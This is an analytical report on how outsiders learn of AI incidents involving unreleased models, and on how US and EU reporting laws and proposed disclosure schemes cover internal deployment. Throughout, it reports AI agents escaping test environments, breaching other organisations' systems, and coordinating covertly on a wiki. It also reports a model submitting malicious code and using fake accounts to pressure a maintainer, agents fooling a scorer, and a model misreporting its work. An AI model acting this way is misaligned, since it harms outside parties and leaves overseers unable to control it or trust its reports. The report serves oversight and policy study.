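Published counts of the agents' posts differ because they cover different things. Reuters reported more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026) reports the researchers' own figures of roughly 17,000 suspected agent edits and about 18,000 posts across all the sites they examined.

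The Reuters report does not name the model that ran the wiki agents, but the version that did the posting was probably unreleased. The tasks resembled those that companies use to train and test models, and Willison describes the agents as models in training. OpenAI may have sold a later version of the same model.

### What OpenAI knew and what it told Congress

Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had learned of the wiki weeks before the story and kept quiet while they dealt with Hugging Face. Four people said some investigators had wanted to look into a broader pattern of agent activity but met resistance, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation.

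Nolan (2026) notes in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* that the company has not said when it found out. Willison presumes that OpenAI shut the agents down on 22 June, which would mean somebody there knew 74 days before the public did. A research team might have stopped a run in June without senior staff hearing about it until August, which would fit both accounts. The activity could also have ended because the run was over.

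On 10 August, 29 members of Congress led by Casar and Doris Matsui wrote to OpenAI, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *House Democrats demand OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs testify on AI hacking incidents*. Among other questions, they asked how often OpenAI's models had gained unauthorised access to the internet from training or test environments.

OpenAI replied on 31 August. It promised closer monitoring and "automated shutdown capabilities", according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says*, and referred the members to reports it had already published. Casar (2026) complained in a second letter that the reply did not answer the question. A footnote in OpenAI's reply acknowledged "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" but did not describe or count them. Those dates fit both the message board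 on OpenAI's server, which was already publicly known, and the wiki, which was not, so no reader could have learned of the wiki from the footnote. Reuters reported the wiki four days later.

OpenAI's explanation, reported in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, was that the episode resembled others it had already shared and that the industry has no standard for disclosing such events. The second point is fair. The first is much weaker, because the wiki episode gave outsiders new evidence. The Hugging Face agents were taking a hacking test, so their hacking was partly what OpenAI had asked for, whereas the wiki agents were looking up facts. Similar behaviour from a second group of agents on an unrelated task looks less like a side effect of one unusual test. Stan (2026), in *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout*, objects that OpenAI publishes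 categories of risk but withholds instances, and scanners need the instances to see how often and in what settings a hazard occurs.

Once people knew what to look for, they quickly found more affected websites. Within five days of the Reuters story, Fortune (2026) reported 12 more, and Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) described volunteers still finding others. Automated scanning did worse. The OECD's incident monitor, which uses AI to write its summaries, created two entries for the wiki: *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates the start to May 2023, and *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates it to spring 2024. Anyone relying on the monitor would have counted the case twice and put the delay at two or three years.

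### The incident at the AI Security Institute

AISI's case was smaller and became public faster. In late July the institute ran models through cyber security challenges 122 times, with live internet access and some safety filters switched off. According to Cyber Daily, agents acted against real people or organisations 19 times across 10 of the runs. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026). The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no real harm.

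The activity lasted from 25 to 28 July. AISI's team noticed it on the 28th, began investigating within an hour and published an account on 4 August. According to Pinsent Masons' summary, AISI's technical report listed possible causes that reflect badly on the institute, including that it had not explicitly told the agents what they must not do online. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and could resume most of its evaluation work by 1 October.

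This is only partly a case of an outsider discovering a hazard. AISI is an outsider, and it found behaviour that ordinary users could not have seen because they cannot switch off a model's filters. But it had also created the conditions for the hazard and was monitoring its own test. The case is mainly useful as a comparison, because it shows a public body disclosing a problem to everyone within seven days of noticing it, despite having good reason to be embarrassed.

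### The delays compared

The table counts each delay from the first harmful or unauthorised activity to the first public account.

| Incident | Began | First to notice | Who knew before the public | Public learned | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DseWiki | 24 May | A moderator, 2 June, who took it for spam | OpenAI officials, for weeks | 4 September | 103 days |
| Takeover of OpenAI's internal server | 26 June | OpenAI's security tool, 27 June | OpenAI; JFrog from 6 July | 5 August | 40 days |
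| Hugging Face intrusion | 11 July | Hugging Face | Hugging Face | 16 July; OpenAI's role, 21 July | 5 days; 10 days for OpenAI's role |
| Further attack on OpenAI's own systems | 19 July | OpenAI's security tool, the same day | OpenAI | 5 August | 17 days |
| AISI's cyber tests | 25 July | AISI staff, 28 July | AISI | 4 August | 10 days |

In every case the public learned of the hazard only after the activity had begun, so none of these disclosures gave any advance warning.

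The delay was shortest in the only incident whose victim had a security team and customers to inform. It was twenty times as long for DseWiki, which had a volunteer moderator and hardly any readers. Five incidents are too few to prove that this difference explains the delays, but it makes sense that an agent swarm would last longer on an abandoned website than inside a technology company.

The true delays are probably longer than these, because the table includes only incidents that are already public. An incident that began on 1 September and took as long to surface as DseWiki would not become public until 13 December. The table will therefore always undercount incidents from the most recent months, and any average delay will leave out the slowest discoveries.

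### Signals that companies choose to give

Some information about unreleased models comes from the companies themselves. On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) added that the company was introducing a process for staff to report safety issues internally. The six reports help scanners, since outsiders might never have found these incidents. But they were published twelve days after the wiki story, and some of the behaviour could have been almost six months old by then. Anthropic had meanwhile disclosed three incidents in which Claude models breached other organisations' systems, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* (2026) lists Meta among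 the companies with something to disclose.

Companies are more eager to show what their models can do. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with an unreleased Claude model. The hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, had been open since 1859. A proof is about the best evidence of ability an outsider could get, because anyone can check it without access to the model or trust in the company. But it doesn't show when the model first became this capable, how many employees were using it or whether it had ever misbehaved, and Anthropic chose when to release the proof.

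Incident reports sometimes reveal models' abilities by accident. OpenAI disclosed in its technical report that one of the models that attacked its systems on 19 July came from the same family as Astra, its next release, though its final stages of training were different. Readers learned from this that by mid-July a model related to the unreleased Astra could take administrator control of part of OpenAI's cloud systems, which is more specific than what most announcements disclose.

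Outsiders can learn from leaked model names or internal documents that a model exists, but rarely what it has done. Leaks are most useful when combined with other evidence. On DseWiki, the edits proved that the agents had been there, but outsiders needed the anonymous sources to learn that OpenAI already knew.

Estimates of computing power help least. Satellite images and chip sales can show roughly how much training a company could do, but not which models it is running or how they behave. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused Anthropic's acceleration, so an analyst who watched only compute would have missed the acceleration.

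### The incidents nobody outside could see

Outsiders discovered hazards themselves only when agents left traces on other people's systems. Hugging Face found an intruder on its servers, and the Nightingale researchers found edits on a public website. The two attacks on OpenAI's systems left no traces that outsiders could find, and OpenAI described them at a security conference only after Hugging Face had drawn attention to the company.

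This makes trends in the number of known incidents hard to interpret. Let E be the number of incidents that touch outside systems and d the chance that an outsider recognises one. Let I be the number that stay inside a company and v the chance that the company discloses one. Then:

expected public incidents = (E × d) + (I × v)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 10 external incidents and 90 internal ones, and that outsiders recognise half of the external incidents while companies disclose 5% of the internal ones. The public hears of about 9.5. If the internal incidents double to 180, it hears of 14. If the number of incidents stays the same but volunteers search harder and recognise 90% of the external ones, it hears of 13.5. Nobody could distinguish these two situations from the count alone, although the first is much more dangerous. If companies disclosed nothing, the doubling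 would not change the count.

Scanners would need the companies' own totals to separate the two, and they do not have them yet. Casar's second letter to OpenAI asked how many times in the past year an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorised boundary. Anthropic did not answer a similar question, according to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026). There are certainly more incidents than the famous ones, as METR's *Frontier Risk Report* documented dozens across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. OpenAI may therefore be prominent in the public cases partly because of where people looked, and because agents signed their posts with the company's name.

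Some serious hazards could go unnoticed by outsiders. A model that tampered with the training of its successor would have everything it needed inside the company, and so would an employee who misused a model with its safeguards removed. A thief who copied a model's weights would have every reason to keep quiet. An optimist could reply that the worst hazards are the most likely to spill over, because a capable agent that escapes its restrictions will usually need something from the internet and will sooner or later disturb somebody who complains. The 2026 cases support this up to a point, but those agents went outside for help they expected to find there.

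The agents in these cases were also easy to notice because they posted thousands of messages, announced their plans in plain language and named their supposed employer. Even so, the wiki was on a public website for three months before anyone recognised it. Outsiders have found no case of a model corrupting its successor, but they would probably have missed one with these methods.

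## Do current laws cover a model that is never released?

OpenAI defended its silence about the German wiki partly by saying that the industry has no standard for disclosing such events, but some laws on the subject exist. California requires large developers to report certain incidents and to send a state agency summaries of the risks of internal use. New York will require much the same from January 2027, and the European Union has its AI Act. But lawmakers based much of the structure of these laws on product regulation, where a company's duties begin when it sells something.

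If a legal duty applies when a company "places a model on the market" or "deploys" it, the duty starts on the day of release. Delaying the release delays the duty, and a model that is never released never triggers it, however much the company uses the model internally. Kwon and Casper trace the problem partly to the assumption that development ends before deployment begins, which no longer holds for frontier AI.

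### Three gaps in the rules

In their January 2026 paper, Kwon and Casper compared the EU Act and its code of practice with the California and New York laws and a federal bill. They found the same three weaknesses in all of them, to different degrees.

One problem is that the rules' scope is unclear. Most of them treat research differently from deployment, but using an AI system to write code for its own successor is both. The company decides how to describe this use, so it can choose the description that carries fewer duties.

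Another problem is that the rules require checks at fixed points, while the system keeps changing. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January, then retrains daily through February and connects to new tools. By March the system may have quite different abilities, but the company doesn't have to disclose anything new if it judged each change minor by its own criteria. An assessed system can also split into several variants that develop separately. Internal deployment may also have no definite start date, because staff often come to rely on an experimental system gradually.

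Even regular reporting can miss a model. Suppose a developer reports every three months, and a new model enters wide internal use on a day unrelated to the reporting schedule. If the company announces the model six weeks later, as Anthropic did at the earliest with Claude Mythos Preview, the chance that a reporting date falls in between is 42/91, or about 46%, so the regulator would more often learn about the model from the news first.

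The last gap is that regulators depend on what companies tell them. A regulator normally establishes that an activity falls under its rules before demanding documents. But the facts that would show an internal model is covered, such as its training compute and what staff use it for, are in those documents. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where American inspectors work on site with live monitoring data, and with drug trials, where companies submit protocols before testing starts.

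### California and New York

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026 (CalMatters, 2025). It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Deploying a model means making it available to a third party, and lending it to outside evaluators does not count. Developers must publish a report about a new model only when they deploy it, so a model that stays internal never needs one.

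The law has separate rules for internal use. A large developer, one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must publish a safety framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risk from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Every three months it must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of that risk. It can choose a different "reasonable" schedule by notifying the office in writing.

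The law requires developers to explain how they review risks before using a model "extensively internally", but Kwon and Casper criticise it for not defining "extensively". Use by a few staff might not count, and only a small number of OpenAI staff used the research prototype that attacked Hugging Face. The quarterly reporting duty applies to internal use of any extent, but it covers only the assessments a developer has made, and the office receives summaries rather than the underlying data.

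New York's law follows California's closely. The governor signed it in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, published by the New York State Senate as the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, is stricter than California's law in several ways. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and an office in the Department of Financial Services must agree to any change in the quarterly schedule for internal-use summaries. The office can pass these summaries to other government bodies, while the equivalent clause in California's law mentions only incident reports and employees' reports. The office may also consider adding reporting requirements.

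Large developers must also register in New York, and the state will publish a list of them. The registration covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, but not models, so scanners will learn who is building frontier AI but not what they have built. The law applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. California's law has no such express limit and may reach developers outside the state, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

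Both states tie most duties to revenue, which leaves a gap for the kind of company that scanners know least about. A well-funded laboratory that sells nothing might never reach $500 million a year unless its affiliates' income pushed it over that threshold. Below the threshold, it would owe no safety framework or quarterly summaries. It would still have to report critical incidents, but the fines for failing to report apply only to large developers.

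### What counts as an incident

"Critical safety incident" has a narrower meaning in both states than the phrase suggests. It covers four things:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or theft or alteration of them, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage
- loss of control that causes death or injury
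- a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

Only deception by a model can trigger a report before anybody is harmed. Under this definition, a developer has no duty to report the theft of a model's weights if nobody has yet been hurt, although few events would be more useful as an early warning. According to a California State Assembly analysis, lawmakers narrowed some categories to incidents that result in harm. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed internal-use risk assessments from what developers must publish.

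OpenAI's incidents in the summer of 2026 may or may not have met the definition. The Hugging Face attack caused no known injuries, so it could qualify only as deception. The agents did falsify some records, but OpenAI could argue that fooling a test's automated scorer neither subverted its controls nor materially raised the risk of catastrophe. The link to catastrophe is even weaker for the wiki agents.

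Suppose the wiki episode qualified as a reportable incident, and somebody at OpenAI recognised it on 22 June, when the main burst of activity stopped. The company would have had to tell California by 7 July, 44 days after the first posts. If New York's law had been in force, the deadline there would have been 25 June. The public would still have learned of the episode only in September, from Reuters, because both states exempt incident reports from their public records laws. For the same reason, outsiders cannot look up whether OpenAI filed anything.

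California must publish anonymised totals each year from January 2027, and New York from January 2028. These could become the first official counts of serious AI incidents, including internal ones. But they will omit any incident that falls short of the definition, and an annual total cannot warn anyone about a particular model.

New York's confidentiality clause also contains what looks like a drafting mistake. It exempts internal-use reports made under section 1421, but the duty to submit them is in section 1422. California's exemption cites the section that contains its corresponding duty, so New York's drafters may have copied California's arrangement without adjusting it. Somebody requesting the summaries could argue that the exemption does not apply, but they would probably still face the ordinary protection for trade secrets. Another part of the law also provides for developers to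 submit the summaries confidentially.

### The European Union

The EU AI Act covers companies that place general-purpose models on the European market. Its heaviest duties apply to models that pose systemic risk, and it presumes that a model does so if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. The Act has no revenue test. A code of practice gives the details, and companies may sign it to show that they comply.

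Developers who sign the code agree to send the Commission's AI Office a safety framework and a detailed report on each model they place on the market. Kwon and Casper conclude that for models used only internally, regulators mainly get the framework, which is a "high-level description" of the company's processes without test results for any particular model.

The code's incident rules are broader than the American ones. They cover serious cybersecurity breaches, such as the theft of model weights, even if nobody is hurt. The initial report is due within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm. The duty to report applies throughout a model's life, and Kwon and Casper interpret this to cover models that the company never releases.

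Article 52 of the Act could reveal a particular model's existence before its release. It requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets the systemic-risk threshold or the provider learns that it will. A notice sent during training would give officials more warning than anything in the state laws. But the rule binds only providers covered by the Act, so a company that plans no release can argue that it does not have to notify the Commission.

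| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Model duties August 2025; Commission enforcement August 2026 |
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties need revenue over $500 million | Same thresholds, for models with a link to New York | Providers of general-purpose models; heaviest duties above 10^25 operations |
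| Internal use | Summaries of risk assessments every three months | Same, but the state must approve any other schedule | Disputed |
| Incidents to report | Death, injury or catastrophic harm; some deception by models | Same | Death and other serious harm, infrastructure disruption, serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days under the code |
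| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office |
| What becomes public | Safety framework; a report on each released model; yearly incident totals from 2027 | Same, with totals from 2028; a list of large developers | Summaries of frameworks and model reports, where needed to manage systemic risk |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

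The 24-hour reports in the American laws go to whichever authority is appropriate, such as the police.

For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, a European fine of 3% would be $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation. That makes the European fine the much more serious threat, provided the Act applies to internal models at all.

### Does the European research exemption cover internal testing?

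The EU has had to take a position on this because of the summer's incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported in October that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the story, the office sent the requests after finding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. It asked about security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, described the requests as enforcement of the Act.

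Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act reaches that far. The agents escaped during tests, and Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system is "placed on the market or put into service". Article 2(1) mentions general-purpose models only in connection with placing them on the market. Under Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, the duties for models should not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. On this reading, a company may test an unreleased model as it likes, and the Act applies only when the company launches something.

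Article 3(11) supports the opposite reading. It defines "putting into service" to include supplying a system for the company's "own use" in the Union. A company whose European staff work with an internal system has arguably put it into service, which ends the pre-release exemption. Kwon and Casper, drawing on an earlier legal analysis by Matteo Pistillo, argue that Recital 97 then covers the underlying model too, because it treats a model as placed on the market once the provider builds it into a system in service. Article 2(6) separately exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but they do not think this exemption covers work that speeds up commercial products. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, likewise warns companies against assuming that a model is out of scope because it stays in-house.

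Kwon and Casper's conclusions are not fully consistent here. If building a model into an internal system counts as placing it on the market, the developer should also owe the AI Office a detailed model report. Yet they conclude that, for internal systems, regulators get only the framework. The text allows either result.

Coverage probably depends on what the model was doing. Of the two models in the Hugging Face attack, the case for coverage is stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI was already selling it and the code requires developers to manage risks throughout a model's life. The case is weaker for the research prototype, which OpenAI never meant to release. But the exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents ended up on another company's live systems. The Act does not settle whether an accidental real-world test counts.

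A model that does a company's daily work falls between these cases. If it writes most of the code for a product on sale, the company would struggle to argue that the model's work is not essential to that product. Anthropic's figure of 90% of internal code could therefore weaken a defence based on the recital. "Own use" also has to be in the Union, so a developer might keep a model out of reach of its European offices.

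Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that the EU considers its existing rules sufficient, while legal experts question how far they extend. Soares also describes another case that raises the issue, Google's disclosure in September that a Gemini model had got into the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test.

The Commission has not made a final decision and was still assessing the two companies' replies in early December (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open that month or be delayed until January. Opening a case would show that the Commission believes it has jurisdiction. Only the EU's courts could settle whether it does, and the Commission might avoid a ruling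 on unreleased models by building its case around those on sale.

### No general federal duty in the United States

The United States has no federal law requiring developers to report on unreleased frontier models. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required companies training models with more than 10^26 operations to tell the federal government about the training, the security of the weights and the results of safety tests. The requirement applied even to models that were never released, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

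In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would have the Department of Energy evaluate advanced models. It has not become law. Kwon and Casper found that the bill's wording would cover internal models but that it would hardly reach them in practice. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request, but officials would first have to know whom to ask. The bill's main sanction is a ban on deploying a model without complying. It defines deployment as releasing the model from the developer's custody, so a company could break the law for years with an internal model without triggering the ban.

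Other federal laws, such as computer crime laws, can still apply to a particular incident, but they don't keep officials informed about what a company is running, so members of Congress had to write to OpenAI to ask how often its models had gone beyond their set limits. A future federal law might also replace the state rules. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and both states can let developers meet their incident-reporting duties by following an equivalent federal standard.

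### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal tests (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that it was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. Jain said it was also more likely to continue tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

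*OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day. Jain added that the company wanted development to be safe inside the company as well as for users. Begeek's *GPT-6.1 Astra ne respecte pas les standards de sécurité d’OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI kept the model's technical base and intends to correct the problems before using it in later GPT-6 models.

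OpenAI has not disclosed how many employees used GPT-6.1 Astra, or for what, but it wrote that it had rolled out the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, internally weeks before launch. If it did the same with GPT-6.1 Astra, staff could have been using it for real work by September.

Because OpenAI cancelled the launch, California law did not require it to publish a report on the model. The model's dishonesty was probably not a critical safety incident under that law. The published descriptions are of the model misleading users about completed work, but deception counts only if it subverts the developer's controls and materially raises catastrophic risk. If employees had caught the model hiding actions from OpenAI's monitors during ordinary work, it would have been much harder for the company to argue that it owed no report.

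That leaves the quarterly summary, which had to include any assessment OpenAI had made of the catastrophic risk from using GPT-6.1 Astra internally. If OpenAI reported by calendar quarter, the summary would have reached the Office of Emergency Services around 30 September, two days after the Journal's story. If it reported at the end of August and had not finished the assessment by then, the next summary would have come at the end of November, nine weeks after the story. Either way, the office would have had to keep the summary confidential. The summary also might not have mentioned the model's dishonesty, which would have been relevant only if OpenAI linked it to catastrophic risk.

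New York would have learned nothing, because its law was not yet in force. From January 2027, a similar model with the required link to the state would lead to a similar confidential summary. The register would show that OpenAI develops frontier models, which is already widely known.

The answer is least certain under EU law. OpenAI did not have to tell the AI Office anything about the model if internal testing is exempt and the model was not used for anything else in the EU. But if European staff used it in their jobs, and this counts as putting it into service, OpenAI may have had to submit a full model report by the time they started, possibly weeks before the news broke.

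Another route depends less on how staff used the model. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, with a single life cycle. If GPT-6.1 Astra came from the same run as GPT-6 Astra, it was legally a version of a model already on sale, and OpenAI's duties to manage that model's risks would have applied during the internal tests. OpenAI might also have had to update its existing report, but only if it had reason to believe that the new results "materially undermined" its earlier safety case. OpenAI would have made that judgement itself, and it could reasonably have argued that flaws in a version it never sold did not undermine the safety case for GPT-6 Astra.

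None of the three regimes clearly required anyone to tell the public about GPT-6.1 Astra. People learned about its flaws from a newspaper and a company executive who agreed to be interviewed. OpenAI had a reason to explain itself because it was cancelling a launch planned for the following weeks. A company would not have that reason with a model built only for internal use.

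## What should companies report about internal models, and to whom?

The laws now in force let developers decide most of what goes into a report on internal use. In 2026, researchers published two detailed proposals for what these reports should contain, and members of Congress have introduced bills that would create federal reporting duties.

### What companies volunteer

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, asked AI companies about internal deployment in its November 2025 survey. Three companies said whether outside safety tests had finished before staff began using a model widely. One said all the tests had finished by then, and another said they finished afterwards. The third said it had at least completed the outside tests of hacking, scheming and situational awareness (a model's grasp of its own circumstances, such as whether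 it is being tested). One company said it had no formal risk management requirements for internal use.

OpenAI referred to its Preparedness Framework, the policy that determines when its models need stronger safeguards. The policy requires extra controls during development for any model that reaches "Critical" capability, or that OpenAI expects to reach it, whether or not the company releases the model. OpenAI said it had no such model.

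Few companies reported keeping thorough records, so some misbehaviour may go unrecorded and therefore unreported. Only one ticked the option for logging all internal use and keeping the logs for at least 30 days. None ticked the option for checking all internal interactions for abnormal activity, though one replied that its safeguards varied with the product and the type of harm.

Anthropic's February 2026 policy extends its risk reports to internal models that may pose risks beyond those of its public models, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI has published an account of how it monitors its internal coding agents.

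Even a good disclosure can come too late to serve as a warning. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview reported that an early version became available internally on 24 February and described a 24-hour alignment check before staff could use the model widely. But Anthropic didn't publish the card until April, when it announced the model.

### Fifteen items to disclose

Charnock and colleagues, of MATS Research, list what developers should report about internal models. They count a model as internally deployed if it does privileged work, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core systems, even if customers can use it too. They think a model's autonomy and the controls on it matter just as much when the model is also sold to customers.

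Their list has 15 items. They leave it to developers to decide what to publish and what to send privately, and call for more research on the question. But they do suggest how to handle many of the items, and those suggestions are listed in the last column of the table.

| Category | What to disclose | Suggested readers |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models are related to public ones; scores on tests of AI research skill; the share of internal computing that runs internal models; how their abilities differ from those of public models | Public: broad or normalised figures, and the model's family after a short delay. Regulators and auditors: the family straight away, and raw computing figures |
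| Usage | Kinds of task; how long models work without human steering; what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how | Public: a broad list of tasks. Regulators and trusted third parties: specific processes, the degree of autonomy and perhaps the review figures |
| Safety mitigations | Safeguards in place; how the company has tried to defeat them; scores on tests of misalignment and of how well people can monitor the model | Public: alignment methods and a general account of safeguards. Regulators and trusted third parties: details that could reveal weaknesses |
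| Governance | Prohibited uses; rules and reporting channels for staff; behaviours monitored and planned responses; how often practices are reviewed; who has access | Public: a summary. Regulators and trusted third parties: details of access and audits |

Charnock and colleagues prefer a standalone report to a section in a system card, because a system card appears only with a release and can leave out work unrelated to that product. They recommend that developers report after any significant change in how they use internal models, or every 90 days, whichever is sooner.

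A company that will not disclose everything could start with four items: the behaviours it watches for and its planned responses, the difference in abilities between its internal and public models, its safeguards, and the share of training changes that experts review. Even a rough idea of the difference in abilities would help outside scanners most.

The list of disclosures recommended by Charnock and colleagues has two omissions that matter for scanners. They considered asking how long each internal model had been in use, but gave this a lower priority. Without a start date, outsiders cannot calculate the release lag. They also recommend disclosing recent incidents, but the list has no separate item for them, so a company could describe its procedure for dealing with a rogue agent without saying how often it had needed it.

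Companies should also report the total number of changes alongside the share that experts review. Suppose experts review 80% of 10,000 changes in one quarter and 80% of 100,000 in the next. The share stays the same, but the number of unreviewed changes rises from 2,000 to 20,000.

### Means, motive and opportunity

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), published in April 2026 by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposes a fuller scheme designed to satisfy the California, New York and European rules with a single report. The developer has to make a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that using the model internally is acceptably safe. The safety case includes one argument about AI systems that misbehave on their own and another about employees or contractors who misuse, steal or tamper with a model.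 Each argument covers means, motive and opportunity.

Evidence about a model's means to misbehave includes benchmark scores, how much of the company's real AI research it can do, and whether it can hide its reasoning. Evidence about motive includes "honeypot" tests, which give the model what looks like an unwatched chance to misbehave, and a log of worrying behaviour in ordinary use. Delaney and colleagues want a low threshold for that log, so that it includes early signs as well as confirmed misalignment. Evidence about opportunity includes which systems the model can reach, how much of its code goes into use without human review, and what share of known bad behaviour the monitors catch.

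As evidence on the risk from insiders, the developer reports how much more the internal model could help someone build a weapon than public models could, how it vets staff, and how many people can use each version, including versions without safety filters. This evidence goes to regulators in a confidential annex because a malicious insider could use it as a guide. Delaney and colleagues consider the material on AI misbehaviour more suitable for a public summary.

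They expect arguments about means to weaken as models improve. Arguments about opportunity need regular testing, since a control that seems sound in design can fail in practice. They expect motive to matter most in the long run, although it is hard to measure because models sometimes fake good behaviour.

The developer decides when to report by working through three questions:

1. Does the system pose a higher risk than anything the developer has released? It may be more capable, have fewer safeguards, or have training that makes misalignment harder to rule out.
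2. If so, does the previous safety case still hold? If it has broken down, the developer sends a full update within 14 days. If only part has failed, a targeted update is enough. A serious unforeseen incident also calls for a new case.
3. If no update is due, have three months passed since the last report? If they have, the developer sends a quarterly one, which may largely repeat the last.

Under this scheme, if Anthropic had decided on 24 February that Mythos Preview invalidated its earlier safety case, regulators would have received a report by 10 March, four weeks before the announcement on 7 April. The scheme would probably also have covered the research prototype in the Hugging Face attack, because it applies to models that extra training has made much better agents, and OpenAI had trained the prototype to be unusually persistent.

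Because internal models are compared with released ones, an internal model falls out of scope once a developer releases a model that is at least as risky, even if the company gives the internal model far more access. Charnock and colleagues would still require a report on each new privileged use, which partly closes this gap.

Delaney and colleagues also leave out theft by outsiders who have no help from an insider, reasoning that an internal model is probably no easier to steal than a public one. Even if that is true, the internal model can be the more valuable target, as AI Frontiers argued, so a regulator would want to know how well the company protects it.

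### Reporting duties in bills before Congress

Two bills from the summer of 2026 take different approaches. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the broader one, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in the U.S. House. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in the Energy and Commerce Committee.

The FRONTIER Act's reporting rules resemble those in the state laws. A developer has to publish a report on a model only when it makes the model available to others. For internal use, a large developer sends a confidential risk summary to a new Under Secretary of Commerce every three months, or on another schedule the official accepts. "Large" means more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. This definition covers far more companies with low sales than the state laws' threshold of $500 million a year, but a laboratory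 that sells nothing would still not have to send a summary.

The bill's incident rules are stricter than the states'. Theft of model weights and loss of control would count as incidents even if nobody was hurt, and the developer would have 72 hours to report them. The developer would also have to state whether the incident involved internal use, which would let officials count internal incidents separately.

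But the bill bans knowingly misleading statements only in the public report on a released model, not in the confidential summaries, where they would be harder to catch. The general federal law against lying to government agencies would presumably still cover the summaries. The Under Secretary's office would also have many duties. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a LessWrong post, lists among them reviewing all the confidential reports from developers, writing rules and licensing evaluators.

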